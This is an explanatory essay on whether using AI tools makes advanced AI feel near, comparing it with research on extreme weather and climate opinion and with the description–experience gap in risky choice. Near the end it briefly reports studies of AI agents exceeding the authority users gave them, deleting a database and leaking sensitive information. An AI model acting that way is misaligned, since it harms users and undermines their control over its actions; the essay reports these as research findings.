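# Direct experience with AI tools and how near advanced AI feels

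## What does it mean for advanced AI to feel near, and what counts as direct experience of it?

Direct experience of AI is what a person learns by using an AI system or living with its effects, rather than by reading or hearing about it. Chatbots, AI systems that answer in conversation, have made this experience common. Roughly half of American adults have used one, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Psychologists and pollsters want to know how this experience affects people's expectations of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It might make such systems and their dangers feel close, but it might also make them feel ordinary. Climate researchers earlier asked a similar question about whether people who live through floods and heatwaves come to see climate change as a nearer threat.

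Two hypothetical accountants in one office use the same chatbot every working day. One gave it a client's tangled ledger and watched it find an error she had spent a weekend on. She now expects machines to do her job and most other desk jobs within about three years. Her colleague uses it to soften his emails. He considers it a handy writing aid, and talk of human-level AI sounds like marketing to him. If a pollster asked how often they use AI, both would give the same answer. Explaining their disagreement requires settling what "near" means, and then what each of them has had experience of.

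### Psychological distance

Psychologists call how far away something feels its psychological distance. Trope and Liberman, in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), measure it from the self in the here and now along four dimensions: time, place, social closeness and likelihood. Someone who expects machines to do most office work by 2029 sees that change as closer in time than someone who expects it by 2070. A data center at the edge of town is closer in place than one in another state. In a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% opposed building one in their own community. Someone who gives AI a one-in-five chance of escaping human control sees that outcome as closer in likelihood than someone who considers it science fiction.

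Perceived nearness is the opposite of psychological distance. It is how soon, how likely and how personally relevant advanced AI or its dangers feel to someone. Social distance shows up most clearly in questions about work. Quinnipiac University found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. One question was about an expectation and the other about a concern, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people expect the losses to affect others rather than themselves.

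According to Trope and Liberman's construal level theory, people picture distant things abstractly and near things concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Weber (2006) applied the idea to emotion in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. Coastal flooding in thirty or fifty years is abstract and stirs little feeling, whereas a hurricane due tomorrow is full of detail and therefore frightening. If that is right, daily use of AI could matter a great deal, because it would turn an abstract thought like "AI will transform the economy" into a concrete one like "the firm won't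 replace Priya when she leaves in March".

The evidence for this link between distance and abstraction is now weak. Calderon and colleagues ran four experiments in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each experiment varied one kind of distance and recorded whether people preferred to describe everyday actions by their purpose (abstract) or by their steps (concrete). In the original study of time, the near and distant groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 in the new experiment. For place the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and for likelihood it was 0.03. For social distance the effect was reversed, at −0.27, but it disappeared when the researchers accounted for some answer options being more pleasant than others. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports a wider check, in which 19 of 20 published studies failed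 to replicate when repeated with samples two and a half times as large.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory, attributing the multi-laboratory failure to inattentive participants, people answering in a second language, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also presents a reanalysis and a new experiment that do show an effect of time. So the effect may be real, at least for distance in time, but we can't assume that people will automatically think about advanced AI in more concrete and vivid terms once it feels close.

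Researchers can measure how close a future event feels, and they can change that feeling. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under some future event. In one experiment, cuts to science funding had pushed a specialist appointment 14 months away; in the other, a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same issue, co-writing raised the sense of closeness by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy views was 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but 0.16 for science funding, where the gain over people who had written about something unrelated was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither topic was AI risk, but the experiments give a good reason not to use support for regulation as a measure of how near someone feels the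 danger is.

### Five beliefs that polls often blur

Pollsters ask about at least five different things under the general heading of "views on AI":

- How capable AI is now. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* is a poll of this kind. Americans who thought AI better at thinking than the average high school student outnumbered those who thought it worse by 27 points. For humans in general the margin was 4 points.
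- How soon advanced AI will come, which is a person's timeline. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, offered answers running from "already exists" to "never".
- How dangerous it will be. Bryson Gillette asked for this separately, as a likelihood from 0 to 100.
- How useful or trustworthy today's tools are. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.
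- How worried the person feels. In the same poll 80% were somewhat or very concerned.

Only the questions about timing and danger directly concern how near advanced AI feels, and even they don't cover whether people expect it to affect them personally. Danger is also a broad term. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that people distinguish abstract scenarios, such as a threat to human survival, from tangible present problems, such as AI systems that amplify prejudice, and take the present problems particularly seriously. A person can therefore be very concerned about AI without feeling that advanced AI is near.

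These beliefs can move in opposite directions, as they have among software developers. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers, describes rising use alongside falling trust. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-written code fell from 43% to 33%. A developer may find a tool both useful and unreliable, and still believe that a far better one will arrive in two years.

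Greater knowledge of AI can also come with both more hope and more fear. Bryson Gillette scored people on how many of 16 items about current AI capabilities they judged correctly. It then asked them about "Expert-level AI", defined as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best people at virtually all of them. Among high scorers, 91% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, by 79% to 48%. They used AI about as often as adults overall, so knowing what AI can do is evidently different from using it a lot.

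Even a question about AI's speed may have little to do with when people expect advanced AI. Quinnipiac University measured surprise when it asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 51% said yes. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly", which is closer to a measure of disapproval. An engineer who expects human-level AI in two years, and thinks progress is on schedule, would answer "about as expected" to the first question and might well answer "about the right pace" to the second, but neither answer would show how soon the engineer expects it.

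People can also expect advanced AI soon without any contact with the technology. Well before ChatGPT, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reported that Americans gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person by 2026. Daily chatbot use therefore can't explain why the public expected them so early. Experts at the time expected such machines much later, and respondents with computer science or engineering degrees also gave somewhat longer timelines than the rest.

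### Kinds of experience

A free chatbot mostly shows its user how well AI handles short requests. Someone who pays for a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, may be judging a considerably stronger system under a similar name. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Someone who gives an agent a day's work learns something about how much AI can do without help, whether the agent succeeds or fails, and that seems more relevant to a timeline for advanced AI than a reworded email does.

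People can also experience AI directly without choosing to use it. A job applicant rejected by screening software may reasonably conclude that AI is already dangerous to people like her, but she has learned very little about when it will match human experts. Secondhand accounts, such as news reports or a colleague's story about what an agent did overnight, are not direct experience, even when they change someone's mind. Neither are the personalized stories in the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, although people wrote them about their own lives.

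People sometimes use AI without noticing. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has published advice that surveys should ask only about conscious use, and about specific activities rather than AI in general. Pew Research Center has asked more broadly how often people think they "interact" with AI, and whether they own a thermostat, doorbell or vacuum cleaner that relies on it. The narrower approach is probably better for studying how near advanced AI feels, because a doorbell can hardly change what its owner thinks about AI if the owner doesn't know it uses AI. However, this approach misses people whom an algorithm has affected without their knowledge.

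Surveys usually measure direct experience with AI by how often people use it, which is a crude measure. Before its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, Gallup tested draft questions by interviewing 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about how they had understood each question and arrived at an answer. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that "daily" was too broad to be the top category. It combined people who used AI once a day with people who used it many times a day, though the two groups differed strongly in their habits and their feelings about AI, so Gallup split the category. Pew Research Center has a similar scale, with "about once a day", "several times a day" and "almost constantly" as separate answers. By contrast, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)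 counts everyone who used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month as "heavy users", so a heavy user in one poll may be a fairly ordinary user in another.

A finer scale would still not separate the two accountants, since both might open a chatbot six times a day. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask which system each one uses and for what tasks.

The Gallup interviews revealed two other problems. Most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them more than it helped, so Gallup's final wording names particular tools and uses. Participants also resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". One South African businessman was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid. He said, "This thing is gonna kill us". A British participant was not so worried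 personally but was worried for people early in their careers, which is another example of social distance. In the end, Gallup asked about each feeling separately. Forty-eight interviews cannot show how common mixed feelings are, but they make it hard to trust any single scale from optimism to fear.

### Why users and non-users may differ anyway

Suppose a pollster finds that heavy users fear AI less than non-users do. Using AI may have calmed them, or people who were already calm may have taken it up while frightened people stayed away. Researchers call the second explanation a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from the effect of joining. Selection is the main reason a gap between users and non-users may not be a result of use.

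*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey in which most non-users had a negative opinion of what generative AI can do and of its impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive and far more likely to recall a good experience. Good experiences may have produced the good opinions. But people who tried a chatbot once, disliked it and gave up would also count as non-users, so opinions may instead have determined who kept using it. Only 6.5% of the sample were non-users.

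The make-up of the groups can easily produce a gap in worry between heavy users and non-users. In Annenberg Public Policy Center data from early 2026, 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But 43% of the non-users did not work at all, compared with 26% of the heavy users. Excluding people who did not work, about 46% of non-users and 42% of heavy users were worried, which reverses the gap. The sample had only 195 non-users, so neither gap is strong evidence of a real difference.

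Researchers can account for some of this by comparing people of the same age or in the same kind of job, but they cannot adjust for traits that nobody measured, such as a taste for new gadgets or a long-standing distrust of technology companies. Selection also occurs among AI users, because they choose which tasks to try. The first accountant may have given the chatbot her ledger because she already suspected that the chatbot could handle it, while her colleague may never have thought it worth trying.

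## How much does living through extreme weather change what people believe about climate change?

Most of the evidence suggests that living through extreme weather changes people's beliefs about climate change only a little, and not for long, even though it makes an abstract danger concrete. People who suffer serious damage may be an exception. Climate researchers have studied this question for about two decades, and they avoid much of the selection problem that arises in comparing AI users with non-users, who differ partly because people choose whether to use AI. Almost nobody chooses to experience a flood.

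### What 73 studies found

In *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers from 2006 to 2019. They searched Google Scholar and considered the first 25 pages of about 16,000 results. They kept peer-reviewed studies with original data that compared weather, or people's reports of it, with belief in climate change, worry about it or support for climate policies. Fifty-two of the papers covered only the United States.

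Howe and colleagues write that 59 of the 73 papers in their review, or 81%, "measure a direct effect on climate opinion". This could mean that 59 papers found an effect, or only that 59 tested for one. The preceding remark, that there is modest support for a link, favors the first meaning. But their summaries of the individual papers include about ten that found no effect or almost none, and about ten more that mainly asked whether people had noticed changes in their local weather. These are too many to fit among the other 14 papers, so 59 is probably the number that tested for an effect. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that four in five studies showed weather changing people's minds, because most of the studies recorded weather and opinion at a single moment and could only show that the two went together.

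The results depended heavily on how researchers measured experience. Thirty-two papers relied on people's own reports of unusual weather or of climate change itself, and 27 of them found that people who reported such experiences were also more convinced or more concerned about climate change. Fifty-one papers used weather records or other outside data, and their results were much less consistent. Some found that people believed in global warming slightly more during a hot week, but the effect faded as the weather cooled. The largest recent American study, with 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017, found a small but robust rise in worry when a state's average temperature was higher. Papers that used combined indices of heat, drought, rain and storms found no link, and the few that followed opinion over several years found little evidence of one.

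Howe and colleagues give no average effect because the studies measured such different things. They do suggest that unusual weather matters less than political party does in the United States, since many years of research would probably have revealed an effect that large.

Studies disagree partly because their methods differ. One might compare yesterday's temperature with belief that the planet is warming, while another compares ten years of drought with support for a tax. A subtler problem is that neighbors share their weather and also tend to share their politics. If the middle of the United States has a cold spell while the coasts are warm, a careless researcher could conclude that cold weather makes people doubt climate change, when the cold states were already more conservative. Comparing each place with itself over time avoids this problem, but relatively few of the papers did so.

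### Four studies in detail

In *Extreme weather events and climate change concern* (2016), Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor matched a large American election survey from 2010 to 2012 with a federal database of storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves. In an article for The Conversation, they compared someone who had experienced an average number of events with someone who had experienced about twice as many. The second person's concern about climate change was about one percent higher, while the difference between Democrats and Republicans was about 20 percent. Events more than three months earlier typically made no difference. The effect on support for policies to adapt to climate change may fade even faster. *Extreme weather has limited effect on attitudes toward climate policies* (2017), which describes a later study that Konisky co-wrote, reports no effect a month after the event.

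An average over everyone who lives near a storm could hide a larger effect on the people whose homes it damaged. In *Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses*, Demski, Capstick and colleagues (2016) studied such people after the floods in England and Wales in the winter of 2013–14. They surveyed a national sample and five badly affected areas, including Hull and a stretch of the Thames west of London. Their respondents included 162 people whose homes or surrounding land the floods had affected and 975 others from across Britain. The interviewers asked about climate change before mentioning flooding, so that talk of the flood would not influence the answers.

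The flooded group saw climate change as a greater threat to themselves and their families, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also much more likely to think it would affect their own area more than most of Britain, by about one standard deviation. But they did not see a clearly greater threat to the UK as a whole or to developing countries, and they were no more likely to worry about climate change from day to day. The two groups also did not differ clearly on when the UK would start to feel the effects, though most people in both thought the effects had already begun, which left little room for a difference. Climate change therefore seemed psychologically closer to the flooded group in place and in whom it would affect, but not in time.

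Demski and colleagues had no interviews from before the floods, so part of the gap may predate them. Someone who lives beside the Severn has reason to think the area is exposed even without a recent flood. People's own accounts of how they changed suggest a smaller effect. According to Climate Outreach, fewer than half of those most affected (46%) said that the floods had raised their concern about climate change, compared with 26% nationally.

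*Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, October 2026) found no overall effect of exposure to extreme weather. In the study, 1,451 Americans made a series of choices between a bigger bonus for themselves and lower carbon emissions. Their choices affected real emissions because the researchers traded emission certificates accordingly. Participants had to move a cursor over boxes to see the figures, which let the researchers time how long each person looked at carbon and money. Democrats spent relatively longer on carbon than Republicans did, and their odds of making the pro-climate choice were about twice as high. Extreme weather in a participant's county during the previous 30 days was not associated with more attention to carbon, and it didn't change the gap between the parties. Exposure over periods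 of up to a year didn't change that gap either. Nearly half of the participants had a recorded event in their county, but they may not have noticed many of those events.

In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather over the past few decades. The survey asked about support for five policies, from protecting forests to raising taxes on fossil fuels. For five of the seven kinds of weather, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in countries with more heavy rain, but neither link remained after the researchers accounted for land area and national levels of belief in climate change.

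Attribution did predict support. Attribution is a person's judgement that a larger process caused an event or that the event is a sign of it. People who thought climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country were more likely to support climate policies, for every kind of weather the researchers considered. But as Cologna and colleagues acknowledge, attribution could be a result of support as well as a cause. Someone who already wants a carbon tax, for example, may be more willing to blame the last flood on climate change. Their exposure figures also describe whole countries, so we can't tell from them how people reacted when their own homes flooded.

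### Where the path from event to belief breaks

For a flood to change what someone believes about climate change, the person has to notice it, connect it with climate change, let it count against what they believed before, and remember it. *How Personal Experience Affects Perception of and Decisions Related to Climate Change* (Brügger, Demski and Capstick, 2021) describes a similar sequence, and there is evidence that every step can fail.

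People notice sudden, unusual events that involve several senses, such as floods, more readily than a slow rise in temperature. Howe and colleagues describe a Florida study in which respondents could not detect five-year increases in local temperature. Brügger and colleagues therefore do not count living in an affected area as personal experience. This is one reason to expect little from studies that record only the county or country where a person lives.

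People can live through an extreme event without connecting it to climate change. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change* (Sambrook, Konstantinidis et al., 2021) discusses an early British study in which flood victims were no more concerned about climate change than other people. They tended to see flooding as a separate problem, with local causes such as road resurfacing. People may also connect an event to climate change without changing their beliefs about it. Residents of Boulder, Colorado, linked a flood there to climate change even though scientific claims about the link conflicted. They felt more vulnerable, but their existing beliefs about climate change stayed the same.

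Some researchers think the results are mixed because extreme weather affects people's views only if they attribute it to climate change. After the British floods of 2013–14, one study found that flooding was associated with a sense of threat from climate change only among people who blamed climate change for the floods. The two newer studies give less consistent support. Cologna and colleagues found that exposure to heatwaves and tropical cyclones was more closely linked to policy support among people who attributed such events to climate change. For droughts, floods and wildfires, the link was stronger among people who made that connection least. Wyss and colleagues found something similar for attention to carbon. Perhaps people who already blame climate change for bad weather are so supportive that another event adds little. Attribution is therefore a good guide to who cares about climate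 change, but an event may still affect people who don't make the connection.

Politics influences both what people notice about the weather and how they interpret it. Sambrook and colleagues cite a national survey of Americans after a 2010 heatwave. Among people in affected places, those who doubted or dismissed climate change were 27% less likely to report a warmer-than-normal summer. In California, precincts within five kilometers of a recent wildfire gave climate-related ballot measures 5 to 6 percentage points more of the vote. But Howe (2021) notes in *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* that the effect was strongest in Democratic-leaning areas and almost absent in Republican-leaning ones. Constant Tra, an economist who had expected disasters to alarm people, told the National Observer (2024) that at best "it kind of nudges people".

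The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to protect what they already believe. Sambrook and colleagues cite a challenge from the political scientists Druckman and McGrath, who argue that people may be trying to reach an accurate conclusion but disagree about which information is credible. Two neighbors who trust different news sources could then draw opposite lessons from the same fire in good faith. Prior beliefs also don't completely determine how people perceive the weather. In Oklahoma and Norway, people's impressions of recent seasons matched the measured weather fairly well, despite some political bias.

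Any remaining effect tends to fade, as Konisky and colleagues found. People can also react less to unusual weather when it happens repeatedly, which is called habituation. Howe describes an analysis of American Twitter posts which found that people at first talked more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but soon stopped remarking on those temperatures when they kept recurring.

Serious personal harm may change people's views even when milder experience does not. In a Norwegian survey, people whose own households had flooded were more concerned about climate change, but people who had only had flooding nearby were not. Across ten American communities hit by disasters, support for climate policy was higher among people who reported personal harm, but damage to the neighborhood was not linked to higher support. Howe concludes that extreme weather has so far mostly reinforced the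 views of people who were already concerned, but that severe harm may shift even people who tend to be unconcerned. This effect would be easy to miss in an ordinary national survey, because few respondents have suffered severe harm, and someone who has just lost a house is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

### Why people's own accounts predict belief better than weather records

Whether people say they have experienced climate change predicts their beliefs about it much better than local temperature records do. This is partly because people who think climate change is a hoax won't say they have experienced it. Demski and colleagues warn that asking people about their experience of climate change can amount to asking what they believe about it.

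Vaguer questions about "extreme weather" or "flooding in your area" avoid naming climate change but leave people to decide what counts. Someone worried about climate change may count a blocked drain as flooding, and someone unworried may forget that their street was under water for a week. One American study in the review by Howe and colleagues fits this explanation well. Self-reported experience was linked to climate beliefs for droughts and cold spells, which leave room for interpretation, but not for tornadoes, hurricanes and floods, which leave little. The weather shown in official records was not linked to beliefs.

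But the self-reports may not be entirely wrong, because weather records miss much of what happens to people. The nearest weather station may be miles away, and a county-wide storm total is the same for a family that lost its roof and one that had no damage. This error makes a real effect look smaller than it is, so the true influence of experience is probably somewhere between the strong link with self-reports and the weak link with records. Demski and colleagues tried to measure it more accurately by asking about a particular winter and a particular property, including the garden and drive, which left people little to interpret.

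Surveys of AI users have the same problem. Asking people whether AI has "changed their lives" is much like asking whether they have experienced global warming, since enthusiasts and alarmists will both readily say yes. Usage logs, or the questions about specific activities that the ITU recommends, would be less open to interpretation.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike a flood, most AI use is helpful or at least convenient. Brügger and colleagues limit their account to bad experiences, partly because these signal that something is wrong and that people need to act. The flood studies therefore can't show whether a year of useful answers makes the dangers of AI feel closer or further away. They are a better guide to people harmed by AI, such as those who lose their jobs to it. If these people react as flooded households did, they will see AI as a greater threat to themselves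 and their town, without necessarily expecting advanced AI any sooner. That would still be a considerable change, because many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but aren't concerned about their own.

Ordinary use of AI tools is more like the warm weather in the temperature studies than the flooding in the flood studies. A warm afternoon in March is harmless, but people can take it as evidence of climate change. In a laboratory experiment that Howe and colleagues describe, being warm increased people's belief in climate change. An impressive answer from a chatbot might similarly make advanced AI seem closer, at least for a while, and a silly mistake might make it seem further away. The laboratory effect was on belief that climate change is real, and an equivalent effect of AI use could change when someone expects advanced AI without changing how much they fear it.

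A flood can be an example of what people fear from climate change, so a person who has been through one knows something about what the next will be like. A chatbot is an early version of the technology people fear, but spending an hour drafting letters with one doesn't show them what losing control of a far more capable system would be like. Flood victims also have to judge whether climate change had anything to do with the flood, and scientists can help by estimating how much warming raised the odds. Chatbot users already know that AI wrote the answer, so the hard part for them is judging how much better such systems will become and how soon, which they can't learn from studying that one answer.

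AI users therefore mostly don't face the question of cause that matters so much in the climate studies, although a worker may still wonder whether AI was the real reason for a layoff. The wider lesson about interpretation still applies. Measured exposure to extreme weather predicted little about people's beliefs in most of the better climate studies, and hours spent with a chatbot may predict just as little about how near advanced AI feels. The two accountants use the same chatbot equally often, and using it for more emails would probably not change the second one's mind.

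Change is easier for users to notice in AI than in the climate. Five years of warming is too slight for most people to feel, while someone who gives a chatbot the same difficult task every few months may see it go from failing to succeeding. But someone who uses it only for easy tasks, such as making an email more polite, may see no improvement because the earlier version was already good enough.

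The partisan split is a less certain guide to opinions about AI, because most of the evidence for it comes from the United States, where climate change has divided the parties for decades. Sambrook and colleagues cite a survey that questioned the same Americans more than once, in which people with strong convictions on either side were the most likely to see their experiences as confirming their views. Experience with AI may therefore have more influence on people who have not yet made up their minds about it. Those who already regard AI as salvation or as a fraud will probably see their experiences as confirmation too.

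The speed at which the effects of weather fade probably does not carry over to AI tools at all, since an effect that disappears within one to three months matters less when the experience returns every day. Habituation is the greater risk for daily users, because people pay most attention to things that differ from what they are used to. A tool that astonished someone in the first week may seem ordinary by the tenth, until a much better version arrives. Daily use also provides far more uneventful experience than the weather does. A year of office work with a chatbot can include hundreds of sessions in which nothing bad happens, and on Weber's account of how people learn from experience, each of them could make a disaster feel a little less likely.

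## Why can long safe use make a rare disaster feel unlikely?

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to act as if rare outcomes matter less than the odds warrant, largely because most of them have seen few or none. People who read the odds tend to act as if rare outcomes matter more than they should. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. They have measured it mostly with small gambles, so applying it to AI is an inference. The situations are similar in that someone who has used a chatbot a thousand times without harm has a long run of good experience to weigh against a few descriptions of disaster.

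### The experiment with two buttons

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Each student faced three of six pairs. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random. They could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

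One pair of options resembles a rare disaster. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking. The stakes were tiny, since a point was worth two cents.

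Rare good outcomes also had less influence on the clickers. When the choice was between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the readers gambled but only 20% of the clickers did. Across the six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Only 25 students in each group saw any one pair, so the figures for individual pairs are rough, but all six differences were in the predicted direction.

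Hertwig and colleagues examined two causes, the first of which was that people took small samples. The median number of clicks was 15 per pair of gambles, or about seven per gamble, and an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. Averaged over all six pairs, 78% of the people who sampled by clicking saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Small samples tend to produce this pattern even without unusual bad luck. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never, 285 exactly twice and 323 more than twice. More people will therefore underestimate the risk than overestimate it.

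The effect on choices was clear in the pair with the rare loss. All twelve students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected gambled, compared with only six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected.

The other cause was recency: people gave more weight to what they had seen last. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and predicted the final choice from the average payoff in each. The earlier half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the later half 75%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so someone who relies on those will tend to neglect it even after a long series. This cause looks less certain since Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, found recency only where people could decide for themselves when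 to stop. Perhaps they stopped once a run of draws had convinced them, in which case the last draws would match the choice even if people had not given them more weight.

### How much of the gap is missing information?

Wulff and colleagues combined 80 data sets covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. On this measure, the gap rose to about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and nearly disappeared when both options were risky. It was also larger for rarer outcomes. Deciding whether to let an AI agent pay the bills or keep paying them by hand is roughly a choice between a risky option and a safe one, the type of choice with the largest gap.

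In 36% of the choices that followed free sampling, the person had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. Someone who has never seen the loss of 32 doesn't know it exists, which is different from giving it too little weight. So experience may only leave people badly informed, rather than distort their judgement.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate these explanations in an experiment at the University of Nottingham. They gave 198 people gambles based on virtual decks of 40 cards, with prizes of up to £16. Some people read the percentages. Others turned over every card in the deck, with or without an on-screen record of the cards. Another group had the record and saw every card, but did not know they had seen the whole deck. The last group saw only 18 cards, so their sample could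 not match the true odds.

The overall gap was 9.35 points, almost the same as the average in the meta-analysis. Seeing the rare outcome too seldom was the only factor that made a clear difference by itself. People who had turned over the whole deck generally gave rare outcomes more weight than the odds warranted, as the readers did, but somewhat less strongly. For example, the typical reader valued a 2.5% chance of winning £16 (one card in 40) as if the chance were about 10%. Among people who had seen every card, the figure was about 4% with the record in front of them and about 2% without it. Only the difference between 10% and 2% was statistically clear, which suggests that memory may matter too.

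If the Nottingham results are right, experience mostly keeps people from learning the odds of rare dangers, rather than making them indifferent to odds they know. That is more hopeful, because better information could correct the error. A user who has never had a serious failure could consult a shared record of other people's failures, and the memory result suggests that the record would work best if the user could see it while deciding.

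Researchers still disagree somewhat about how complete this explanation is. Wulff and colleagues looked at choices in which the outcomes people had seen closely matched the true odds, and still found a gap in five of six gambles. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) also concludes that a gap remains after allowing for unrepresentative samples, and describes extreme cases in which people neglect rare events completely. The Nottingham gambles had no losses. The worst result was winning nothing or the smaller of two prizes, so the experiment could not show how people treat a rare disaster after seeing a fair sample.

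### Weber's two pathways to feeling at risk

Weber used the early experiments to explain why climate change frightened so few people. Weber argues that suffering bad consequences personally, usually more than once, makes people feel at risk more effectively than thinking about a statistical summary from experts, and that when feeling and calculation disagree, people usually follow their feelings. A person can therefore accept an expert's estimate that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and feel no alarm.

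Weber's main example is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Parents who look up its side effects read that up to 1 child in 1,000 will get a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 will have a seizure, and some decide against it. Doctors have the same figures, but they also remember thousands of injections after which nothing happened. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, calculated how long such a record can last with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If there are two seizures per 10,000 doses, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one.

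In this case the people with experience reach the better decision, since the vaccine prevents far more harm than it causes. Weber worried that the same process would leave people too calm about climate change, because few of them had noticed any serious harm from it. Climate scientists were more alarmed, partly because some of them had seen the effects of warming in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and partly because they had been trained to trust statistics and models.

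Hertwig and Wulff add the case of Vesuvius, where nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never experienced an eruption. Hertwig and Wulff also report that warnings influence people less when they have already had safe experience than when they are just starting. If that is true of AI, someone who used chatbots for three years before hearing a serious warning would be harder to alarm than a newcomer. Hertwig and Wulff describe their own use of the laboratory results as an extrapolation, and applying those results to AI extrapolates further than applying them to vaccines.

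Weber also predicted the opposite error. If people give the most weight to recent events, their concern should rise too high just after a rare disaster and then fall again. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers that partly fits this prediction. After a severe collision, the drivers were more cautious for at least two months. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level. In laboratory gambles, the reaction can be slower. According to a summary in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people at first behave as if a rare event has become less likely to happen again. Their sensitivity to it reaches a low point about three trials later and a peak after 12 to 15 trials.

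A bad experience can also stop people from learning more. Hertwig and Wulff call this the hot-stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and never goes near a stove again, even a cold one. A company that bans AI agents because one deleted a database won't learn from its own use whether later agents are safer.

### Evidence from people who use AI

The evidence from AI users is indirect. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 23 kinds of failure, such as exceeding the authority a user had given or running for hours without making progress. They then described these failures to 73 experienced users. Users who had encountered a failure considered it easier to notice than did users who thought it plausible but had never encountered it. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered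 hardest to notice.

In the gambles, people saw the outcome of every click, but an agent can fail without its user noticing. A record of safe use may therefore include missed failures, possibly some of the worst ones. Users also often didn't remember failures until Mittal and colleagues described specific scenarios to them. It isn't clear why experiencing failures was associated with noticing them. Experiencing a failure may teach people to recognize it, or people who are good at spotting failures may be more likely to know they have had them. The study also provides little evidence about the gravest failures. Agents running without making progress was among the most common failures participants had experienced, while leaking sensitive information was the least common.

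Long safe use may also change how closely people watch a system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. On the trip that killed him, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. This fits the idea that uneventful trips had made a crash feel unlikely, but a single case can't show that they did.

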